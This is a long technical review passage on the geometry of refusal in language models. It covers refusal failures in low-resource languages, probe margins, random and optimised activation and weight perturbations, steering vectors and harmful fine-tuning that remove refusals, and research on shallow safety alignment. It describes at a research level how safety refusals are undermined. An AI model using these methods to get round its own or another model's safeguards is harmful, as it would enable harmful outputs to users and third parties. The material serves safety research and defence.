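Translating requests tests whether these distances predict refusal, since the meaning stays roughly the same while the refusal rate changes a lot. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave the same requests to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages most common on the web, such as English and Japanese. In six languages that are rare online, including Swahili and Khmer, they refused 43.9%. Qwen refused 89.5% in English and 4.4% in Amharic.

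The researchers computed one direction from the ten common languages and projected requests in the other languages onto it. The projection still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, but the scores of harmful requests in the rare languages had shifted downward. Suppose harmful requests average 10 in English and harmless ones average 0, so that a threshold of 5 separates them well. If the averages in Amharic are 4 and −6, the gap is the same, but most harmful requests fall below the threshold.

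In Qwen, steering along the direction restored many refusals, and requests in the rare languages needed stronger steering than those in the common ones. We would expect this if the rare-language requests started further on the answering side of the boundary. However, Google Translate produced most of the non-English requests, so unnatural wording could account for part of the shift.

Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the activations and set its threshold $\tau$ separately for each rare language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The software strengthened the refusal signal when the classifier flagged a request as harmful and weakened it otherwise. Across the six rare languages, refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. They measured each request's distance from the threshold as $|g(x) - \tau|$, where $g(x)$ is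 the classifier's score. The table gives the average distances, which are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still answered | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

In all three models, the harmful requests that the models still answered were closer to the threshold, on average, than those the software corrected. The harmless requests that the models began to refuse were also closer, on average, than those they kept answering. Both kinds of mistake were therefore more common near the threshold. The difference between the two harmful groups was small in Llama, and because these are averages, the groups may overlap considerably.

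The absolute value does not show which side of the threshold a request was on, which matters for explaining the remaining failures. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had correctly flagged only 6.3%, so nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were classifier errors. The classifier had flagged 50.3% of the harmful requests that Llama still answered and 67.8% of those that Qwen did. In Amharic, Qwen answered 52.1% of all harmful requests even though the classifier had flagged them and the software had strengthened the refusal signal. These requests were still on the answering side of Qwen's refusal boundary, despite being on the harmful side of the classifier's.

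### The margin from layer to layer

A classifier at one layer gives a single distance, but a request passes through dozens of layers. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), Sim and Park measured a margin at every layer of nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from seven safety benchmarks. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed three margins, each positive on the safe side. The simplest compares the distances to the two class means:

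$$m_\ell^{\text{centroid}}(h) = \lVert h - \mu_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert h - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}} \rVert$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. This is zero wherever the two distances are equal, which is the plane halfway between the means and perpendicular to the line joining them. It is the same plane as the midpoint on the refusal direction if both use the same examples. The second margin is the score of a linear classifier fitted at that layer. The third compares the average distance to the eight nearest unsafe examples with the average distance to the eight nearest safe ones.

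Sim and Park summarised how each margin changed with depth and used the summaries to predict whether a prompt was unsafe. Summaries of the margin's level, such as its final value or the share of layers on the unsafe side, gave an AUC of 0.954. Summaries of its movement toward the unsafe side gave 0.900, and adding these to the level summaries raised the AUC only to 0.955. Unsafe prompts therefore tend to stay on the unsafe side through many layers rather than swing there suddenly in late layers.

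The best single layer scored 0.941, so reading all layers seems to add little. It helps more when false alarms must be rare. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts, the full method caught 75.0% of unsafe prompts, compared with 68.6% for the best single layer.

The fitted boundaries separated safe and unsafe prompts less well when the prompts were unfamiliar. The researchers trained on six benchmarks, tested on the seventh, and measured the distance between the safe and unsafe groups relative to the spread within each. When the seventh was one of the three hardest benchmarks, the linear classifier's separation fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 in testing, while the centroid margin's fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. A large distance from a fitted plane can therefore partly reflect how closely the plane follows its training examples. Even the centroid margin, which did best on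 these three benchmarks, detected only 37.5% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Why a probe's boundary may differ from the model's

The distance to the boundary of a classifier trained on activations, often called a probe, may not be a refusal margin, partly because of how the training data is labelled. *Geometry-Lite* learns from prompts labelled safe or unsafe, so its boundary separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, and a model may still answer a prompt well inside the unsafe region. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by training on whether the model refused under greedy decoding.

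*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to prefer such labels. Late activations were 7.4 percentage points better than the words of the prompt at predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer, but at most 3 points better at predicting whether an answer was correct. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode that outcome, whereas correctness depends on facts that the model may not represent.

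Predicting refusals perfectly isn't enough to locate the boundary, because many planes can separate the same examples. Suppose an activation has two numbers, refused requests cluster around (3, 3), and answered ones cluster around (−3, −3). A plane where the first number is zero separates them perfectly, and so does a plane where the second is zero. If the later layers use only the first number, a request at (0.2, 5) is 5 units from the second plane but 0.2 from the boundary that determines the reply. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so there are many more ways to make this kind of error.

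*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that a probe can find information that the rest of the model doesn't use. It studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, so users can save computation by stopping early. After one loop, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.960 to 0.982 in three models. Scoring the same activations along the refusal direction from full depth gave 0.880 to 0.966. The information was already present after one loop, but partly along a direction that the final stage doesn't use. Stopping early removed the fewest refusals in the model whose early direction was closest to its final one (cosine 0.842), though with only three models this pattern is suggestive at most.

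The probe also reads the activation before the model writes its reply. A request can be on the refusal side at the end of the prompt and still get an answer if the model samples an unlikely first word. In models that reason before answering, the signal can also change during the reasoning. To turn the distance from the probe's boundary into a margin, researchers have to move the activation and find the point where the reply changes.

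### Scoring whole models

Distances may be more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for judging individual requests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, proposed a Refusal Alignment Score for this purpose. The method takes refusal directions from an official chat model, then measures the average cosine similarity between those directions and a modified version's activations on harmful requests. If $s$ is this average, the modified version's drop is

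$$d = s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{modified}}$$

The researchers rescaled the drop using other versions with known compliance rates, so that a rescaled drop $\tilde{d}$ near 1 is typical of versions that comply with at least 80% of harmful requests. The score is then

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{5(\tilde{d} - 0.75)}}$$

A version with no drop scores 97.7, and one with a rescaled drop of 1 scores about 22.

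Across 18 versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen not used in the calibration, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests the models did not comply with. It put 83% of pairs in the right order. Within the Gemma family, the ordinary correlation was 0.994 but the rank correlation was only 0.771, so the score evidently separates very different versions better than it ranks similar ones.

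For some versions in the calibration data, alignment doesn't match behaviour. One modified Gemma had a lower average similarity than the official model (−0.026 against 0.037) but complied with fewer harmful requests (7.6% against 23.0%). The score is defined so that every official model gets 97.7, so the official Gemma would get that score despite complying with nearly a quarter of the requests. Huang and colleagues warn against reading the score as a probability of safety. It also doesn't measure distance from the refusal boundary, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation and the average hides the requests nearest the boundary.

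### A few components or many?

How informative a distance is also depends on how many parts of the model produce the refusal. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) traced much of the refusal behaviour in eight chat models to about 0.1% of their MLP neurons. Base models had similar neurons in their late layers, but these did not control whether the models refused. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that training mainly connects existing information about harm to refusal words.

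Wollschläger and colleagues found independent refusal directions, which suggests that several mechanisms can each support a refusal. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or based on treating it as human. They also cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A measurement of the undisturbed model would miss such backup features, so the model's margin could be wider than its activations suggest.

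The two findings are compatible. Suppose three neurons each add 4 to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total is above 5. Disabling any one neuron leaves a total of 8, so a tester who disables them one at a time will conclude that none is necessary and that refusal is redundant. A tester who disables all three will conclude that refusal depends on three neurons out of millions. Neither result shows how many backups there are or whether other small sets of neurons also control refusal.

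In this imaginary model, the margin depends on how a disturbance is distributed. Lowering one neuron's contribution by 4 leaves the refusal intact, but lowering all three neurons' contributions by 2.5 each reverses it. A disturbance spread evenly over millions of neurons would need to be much larger overall to have the same effect on those three.

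## How much random disturbance can refusal withstand?

A tester can measure how easily refusals fail, without knowing which neurons produce them, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the model's activations or weights and recording when refusals turn into answers. Most refusals survive large random changes, but a much smaller targeted change may reverse them.

### Noise in the activations

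In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise, random amounts drawn from a bell curve, to each number in the activations of several open models. Harmful output rose by up to 27%, and deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. Step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact, so the rise was not just a result of general damage to the models.

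Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested one random direction at a time. They drew a vector $v$ of length 1 and added it to the activation $h$ at a middle layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = c \cdot \mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and $c$ sets the steering strength. The researchers added the same vector at every token of the prompt and the reply, except special tokens. They tried 1,000 directions on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, using greedy decoding. Without steering, the models answered none of these requests.

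The researchers chose disturbance strengths that had little effect on the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, a strength of 0.75 lowered the score by less than 1%, and 4.6% of the model's replies were harmful. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 3.8% of replies were harmful at a strength of 0.5. The judge had instructions to count incoherent replies as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain these figures. People checked 100 Llama replies that the judge had marked harmful and agreed with the judge on 94.

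A strength of 0.75 is a large disturbance, since it adds a vector three quarters as long as the activation. Most refusals apparently withstood it, although the replies counted as safe include any incoherent ones. Failure rates varied by topic. Llama gave harmful answers 13% of the time to requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% to those about economic harm or sexual content.

### How far does noise push along the refusal direction?

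Some random vectors may disrupt refusal because they happen to push against the refusal direction. The size of that push depends on the number of dimensions. If a vector of length 1 has $d$ components, their squares add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical component is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has about 1/64 of its length, or 1.6%, along the refusal direction or any other direction chosen in advance.

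Suppose an activation is 100 units long. Steering with a random vector at a strength of 0.75 adds 75 units, but only about 1.2 of them lie along the refusal direction, and half the time they point toward more refusal. Even the strongest push toward compliance from 1,000 random vectors would be only about 3.8 units. That could reverse a refusal very close to the boundary but not one 10 units away.

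Korznikov and colleagues looked for such a push in a related experiment. They steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of which had nothing to do with harm. Again, 4.6% of the replies were harmful answers. The 30 features that reversed the most refusals had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, and the researchers concluded that these features must work in some way other than through that direction.

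These cosines are weaker evidence than they look. The seven features the paper lists individually have cosines between −0.022 and 0.024, about the size expected of random vectors. But even a random vector has a slight effect, which might be enough to overturn a refusal near the boundary. The researchers also didn't measure the cosines of the random vectors themselves.

A random vector that reversed a refusal in one category was rarely more likely than average to reverse one in another. If refusal depended only on position along one direction, a vector that reversed a firm refusal would also reverse every less firm one. Random vectors therefore seem to disrupt different refusals in different ways, perhaps by disturbing the calculations that later produce the refusal signal. This would also explain why, on the one request used to compare layers, steering had much less effect at a late layer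 than at an early or middle one.

### When the steering vector isn't random

Overlap with the refusal direction matters much more for vectors that developers might use. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on harmful answers in six models.

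In five models, steering vectors that pointed against the refusal direction produced more harmful answers, and those that pointed along it produced fewer. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, showed no such relationship. These results come from requests in a format known to weaken refusals. With plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points.

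Li and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which consistently reduced the vectors' effect on safety. This is good evidence that overlap with the refusal direction causes much of that effect.

The two studies are compatible. Trait vectors come from differences between real activations, so they can overlap with the refusal direction far more than expected by chance, and the overlap then largely determines how refusals change. A random vector's overlap is tiny, which leaves more room for other effects, but it may still contribute. For Qwen2.5-32B, the fitted line implies that an overlap of 1/64 changes the rate of harmful answers by about 3 percentage points per unit of steering strength. This estimate is rough because the two studies scaled their vectors differently.

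A vector can also weaken refusals by changing how replies begin. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) steered three chat models toward writing in JSON, a format for structured data. The researchers computed the vector from the difference in activations with and without an instruction to use JSON. Steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61–69% to 69–81%, but the models also answered harmful requests more often.

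Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the first few tokens, where steering makes the reply more likely to start with structured text, such as a JSON bracket, and therefore less likely to start with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". Epifantsev and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models lettered options to choose from.

### How likely is the original refusal after a disturbance?

Counting reversed refusals misses disturbances that weaken a refusal without reversing it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, therefore measured how likely the model's original reply remained after they disturbed its activations. For a request $x$ and original reply $y$, they computed the negative log-likelihood:

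$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A rise of 2.3 in a reply's negative log-likelihood means that exact reply has become ten times less likely. Random noise consistently raised this value for refusals, which shows they are sensitive to noise. But the value also rises when a model switches from "I can't" to "I cannot" or starts writing nonsense. It is useful for detecting weakening early, though a judge must still determine whether the model has begun to comply.

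To count actual reversals, the researchers ran 100 AdvBench requests through 12 open models and added noise before each new token, repeating the test at every intermediate layer. They scaled the noise to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation. This also gives the noise the same length as the activation, which corresponds to a strength of 1 in the earlier formula.

| Model | Harmful answers at the worst layer | Harmful answers at one or more layers |
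|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 45% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 41% | 96% |

The chat versions almost never gave harmful answers without noise, but adding noise brought their rate of harmful answers much closer to that of the base versions, which have had no refusal training.

The last column makes refusals look weaker than any single disturbance would, because each request gets about 30 chances to fail. If noise at each of 32 layers independently reversed a refusal 10% of the time, 97% of requests would fail at one or more layers. The worst-layer figures avoid this problem but are still roughly ten times those of Korznikov and colleagues. Longer noise vectors probably explain part of the difference. The studies also used different judges, and Gu and colleagues chose the worst layer after seeing the results.

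They also tested whether training could make refusals more robust. They collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which a disturbance had produced a harmful answer, and used them to identify the most fragile layers. They then fine-tuned models while adding disturbances at those layers. Refusals held up better on cases not used in training, and general performance did not suffer.

### Why a disturbed model still makes sense

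A model can write coherent text even after noise as large as the activation itself is added. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, argue that later layers correct much of the disturbance. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length fixed, and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. In the regions around activations from real text, which they call basins, the output changed slowly, so the layers were pulling nearby points closer together.

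Turning an activation in a random direction changed the output fastest at about 90 degrees. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding noise at a strength of 0.75 turns the activation by about 37 degrees, and a strength of 1 turns it by about 45 degrees. This suggests that the noise in both earlier studies was often too weak to push activations out of their basins, which would explain why the models still worked. The comparison is only approximate because adding noise also lengthens the activation.

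Many activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct had two basins nearby along the refusal direction. Activations from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in one basin, and activations from an answer about why the sky is blue lay in the other. When the researchers moved only the activation for the first token of the sky answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations for later tokens tended to fall in that basin too.

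This fits the idea of a refusal margin well, since an activation would have to leave one basin and reach the other before the reply changed. However, the demonstration covers only one harmless and one harmful request. It also moves a reply only toward refusal, so it doesn't show how much disturbance a refusal could withstand.

### Noise in the weights

A disturbance to the weights affects every layer at once and remains in place for every request. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to the weights of four chat models and introduced the term "safety basin". For model weights $\theta$ and a random direction $\hat{d}$, they measured

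$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d})$$

where $S$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the changed model answers. They scaled $\hat{d}$ so that its length in each layer equals the length of that layer's weights. At $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the change is a tenth as long as the weights.

Each model kept refusing about as often as before when the random changes to its weights were small. Beyond a certain size of change, refusals failed almost all at once. This threshold differed between models and was higher for a larger model.

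The researchers summarised the basin with a score called VISAGE. With one random direction, it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\, 0.5)}\left[S_{\max} - S(\alpha)\right], \quad S < S_{\max}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is 100 and $\alpha$ takes every value between −0.5 and 0.5 with equal probability. They averaged the score over three directions, which came close to the average over eight.

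Suppose a model refuses everything for $\alpha$ between −0.2 and 0.2 and answers everything outside that interval. The refusals cover 40% of the sampled range, so the score is 40. Widening the basin to ±0.3 raises it to 60. This assumes the average includes all the sampled points, as the paper's description suggests. If the condition $S < S_{\max}$ instead removes the points where the model answers everything, both basins would score 100, and the score would not depend on their width.

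VISAGE separates models that perform similarly on an ordinary refusal test. Of 520 AdvBench requests, Llama 2 7B answered one, Llama 3 8B two, Mistral 7B six and Vicuna 7B 13. The VISAGE ranking follows the same order, except that Llama 3 is ahead of Llama 2. The score therefore reflects more than the refusal rate, but four models are a small test of it.

### What happens at the edge of the basin?

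The sharp edge could mean that refusals fail suddenly or that the whole model breaks down. Peng and colleagues judged responses by searching for refusal phrases, a method that would count gibberish as compliance. But they report that the models still wrote fluently when compliance was high, and that general ability declined gradually.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found instead that knowledge, mathematics and coding have basins too, with nearly constant scores inside and a collapse outside. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for basic language ability, so refusals failed at roughly the point where the model stopped working. The safety basin was much narrower in a newer Mistral model, which is more worrying because a random change could remove refusals from a model that still works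 well.

The test also makes the edge look sharper than the underlying change, because it records only whether each reply is a refusal. Chen and colleagues found basins mainly when they scored generated replies as right or wrong, but performance changed smoothly when they measured likelihoods.

In the two-option example, noise could shrink a refusal's logit gap from 12 to 1 without changing the greedy output, but the chance of complying at temperature 1 would rise to 27%. Peng and colleagues used sampling settings equivalent to greedy decoding, so this kind of weakening might not show up in their basins.

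Chen and colleagues argue that this cutoff doesn't fully explain the basins, because the wording of replies often changed inside a basin while the final answers stayed correct. The later layers may correct some disturbances, as they seem to do for activations. But a stable verdict doesn't show that the logit gap stayed the same.

### Wide in most directions and narrow in a few

Testing a few dozen random directions can establish that most directions are safe. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions caused no measurable loss at one small noise level. A tester can support such a claim with only 44 random directions if all of them pass, because $0.9^{44}$ is just under 1%. Nearly a tenth of all directions could still be harmful.

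They then used optimisation to search for the most damaging direction. Changes in this direction were the same length as the random ones, but every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Fine-tuning also moves the weights in a particular direction, and the basin's width depended on the training data. When the researchers moved Qwen2.5-7B toward an official version trained on similar data, the safety basin looked much like the one for random changes. It was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. In the direction of ten steps of training on harmful examples, refusals failed quickly while other abilities survived. (Rounding errors in quantized models are another case in which nobody chooses a direction but the changes still have a pattern.)

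Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and called the result the alignment direction. Refusals persisted when the weights were moved a long distance along this direction, but failed quickly when the weights were moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. *AsFT* describes this pattern as a narrow safety basin.

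In Llama 2 7B, the harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. Yang and colleagues infer that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is the main danger. The cosine is weak evidence for this, because in a space with billions of dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones that leave refusals intact.

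They compared the harmful direction with random ones and found an average cosine of 0.0085, which is also hard to interpret. A formula cited by Peng and colleagues gives an expected value of about 0.00001 for two random directions among 7 billion weights, so the directions compared were probably not drawn at random from the full set of weights.

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and penalised movement of the weights perpendicular to the alignment direction. The model gave harmful replies 4.0% of the time, compared with 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and was equally accurate on the intended task. But nearly all possible movement is perpendicular to any one direction, so the penalty may have worked mainly by keeping the weights close to where they started.

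### Why random tests miss the shortest path

Suppose the decision boundary is a flat plane one unit away from a model's weights. A change aimed straight at the plane reaches it after one unit. A random change to $n$ weights has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in that direction. Half of all random changes move away from the plane, and the rest must typically be about $\sqrt{n}$ units long to reach it, which is about 84,000 units for a model with 7 billion weights. The same calculation for a random change to an activation with 4,096 dimensions gives 64 units.

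Trying more random directions barely helps. Among 1,000 of them, a step along the one that points most directly at the plane would still have to be about 26,000 units long to reach it. In practice, refusals probably fail well before that, because real boundaries curve and a large random change damages the rest of the model. Still, the calculation shows how a model could withstand heavy noise and be very close to a boundary.

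Chosen disturbances to activations also reverse more refusals than random ones. When Gu and colleagues replaced random noise with vectors chosen to produce harmful answers, the worst-layer rate rose from 41% to 82% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 45% to 74% in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. These increases don't measure how much shorter a chosen vector could be and still reverse refusals, because random vectors of the same length already reversed many. A better test would shrink the chosen vector until the refusals returned, then compare its length with that of the random noise needed to reverse them.

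Chen and colleagues prove that the width of the basin limits the damage from any change to the weights, even the worst one, but only for a smoothed version of the model. The ordinary models they tested had wide basins in random directions but still collapsed at the first step in the worst direction.

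## Does a thin margin mean that safety training is shallow?

A thin margin does not mean that safety training is shallow, because either can occur without the other. The margin is how much must change before the model answers instead of refusing, while depth is how far into a reply the effects of training extend. Many researchers do describe current safety training as shallow, meaning that it changes the model's output mainly in the first few tokens of a reply.

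### Comparing a trained model with its base version

To measure depth, researchers run a trained model and its base version over the same text and compare their predictions at each position. For a request $x$ and the part of the reply before position $k$, written $y_{<k}$, the KL divergence is

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

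where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions separate. Training is shallow if $D_k$ is large for the first few tokens and small after that.

The term "shallow" comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They had a modified version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set, then ran the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B over these answers. In both families, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more in the first few tokens than later. The chat models would rarely begin such an answer, but given its opening, they predicted the rest much as the base models did.

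Even base models usually continue a refusal once the reply opens with one. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. Training could therefore make a base model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. If such a model's reply doesn't open with a refusal, it often goes on to give the harmful answer.

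A large divergence at the first token does not show that the margin is wide. Suppose a base model has two possible first tokens and starts with the refusal 20% of the time. If training raises this to 99%, the divergence is 1.54 and the logit gap is 4.6. If training raises it to 99.999%, the gap grows to 11.5, but the divergence only reaches about 1.61, which is its limit in this example.

### Training a model to recover

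If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the reply was a refusal from the start. In the other half, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, then switched abruptly to the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

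Afterwards, the model diverged much more from the base version late in the harmful answers. The share of harmful replies also fell:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, a second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

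The first two rows are good evidence that a model can learn to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. General usefulness fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The sampling results are harder to interpret because half of the training examples were ordinary refusals, which may have widened the gap at the first token. The model could have failed less often because it began fewer harmful answers, recovered from more of them, or both.

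A second experiment tested how much the refusals depended on the opening tokens. Fine-tuning the original chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strongest on the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%, so roughly preserving those few predictions was enough to keep most of the refusals.

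### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

The training data is part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of recovering from a harmful start. Data that ranks one reply above another has a similar bias. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut such replies short at various points and found that the signal separating the better reply from the worse one is often concentrated in the early tokens.

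A model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little practice at stopping once it has begun to comply. Reinforcement learning could provide that practice, since the model learns from its own replies, but such a model rarely produces a harmful answer for the grader to penalise. If it begins to comply once in 1,000 replies, 10,000 training replies contain only about ten chances to learn to stop. A wider margin at the first token makes these chances rarer, which can help keep safety training shallow.

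Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look for the cause in the base model's confidence. They assume that after some position, the base model gives each next token of a refusal or a harmful answer a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. Fine-tuning gives such well-expected tokens almost no push, so they teach the model very little. They prove that at these positions the gradient of the next-token probabilities, which shows how strongly a change in the weights would affect them, is smaller than

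$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. They also prove that the base model's confidence survives each training step in a slightly weaker form. If the steps are small enough and there aren't too many, predictions late in the reply stay close to those of the base model.

Real models only loosely fit the assumption. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is still high for ordinary language, where the same thought can be worded in many ways. However, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the theorem only limits the gradient to $C$, which is looser than the limit of $C/2$ that softmax already guarantees. A token with a probability of 0.5 also still gets half of the largest possible push. The theory therefore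 explains why late tokens contribute less to training than early ones, but not why they would contribute almost nothing.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises the expected harm of a model's own replies, with a penalty for departing from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first $t$ tokens. Young shows that the gradient is a sum of one term per position:

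$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Bigl[\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The covariance measures whether the choice of token at position $t$ affects how harmful the reply will be. Suppose every reply that opens with "Sorry" is harmless and every reply that opens with "Sure" is harmful. The first token then fixes the expected harm at 0 or 1, so the covariance is zero at every later position and those positions get no training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the remaining tokens no longer affect harm.

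The horizon is less sharp in real replies, because a model could open with "Sure" and still stop before giving any dangerous detail. For such replies, Young proves that the size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, where $I_t$ measures how much the expected harm varies with the choice of token. If the first token alone determines whether the reply is harmful, and the model complies with probability $p$, then $I_1 = p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 at a logit gap of 2.2 and about 6 in a million at a gap of 12. Even the first token therefore provides little signal once the model refuses firmly.

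All positions share the same weights, so a change aimed at the first token can also alter later predictions without making them safer. Young therefore recommends measuring both the divergence and the recovery probability, which is the chance that a model turns back toward refusal at a given point in a harmful reply.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the trained and base models fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later. The two models therefore still differed late in the reply. But the tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so some of the late divergence may be stylistic.

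Bach and colleagues give two reasons for the early concentration. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive gradients from many parts of the reply. They also argue that the longer context behind later tokens dilutes the signal. The second reason is less convincing, because a language model passes every token through the same number of layers and each token has its own term in the training objective.

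These explanations are compatible, and all concern standard training. Young calculates that a reward for recovery would add a fixed amount to the log-odds of a recovery token, such as "Sorry", at positions beyond the horizon. Adding 5, for instance, would raise a 1% chance of recovery to 60%. But the trained model would also differ more overall from the base model, which could harm its other abilities.

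According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, the evidence for shallowness applies to selected models and settings but does not show that safety as a whole is merely a filter added to the model.

### Four combinations of margin and depth

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply only if it opens by complying, with probability $a$, and then continues with the harmful answer, with probability $c$. The chance of a harmful reply is $a \times c$. The first-token margin determines $a$, and the depth of training determines $c$. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case where $a$ is 0 and $c$ is 1, in which the model never gives a harmful answer even though its training has no depth.

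The table uses logit gaps of 12 and 1.5 at temperature 1, and assumes that a shallowly trained model carries on 95% of the time and a deeply trained one 3% of the time.

| Margin and depth | Opens by complying | Carries on | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and shallow | 6 in a million | 95% | 6 in a million |
| Wide and deep | 6 in a million | 3% | 2 in 10 million |
| Thin and shallow | 18% | 95% | 17% |
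| Thin and deep | 18% | 3% | 0.5% |

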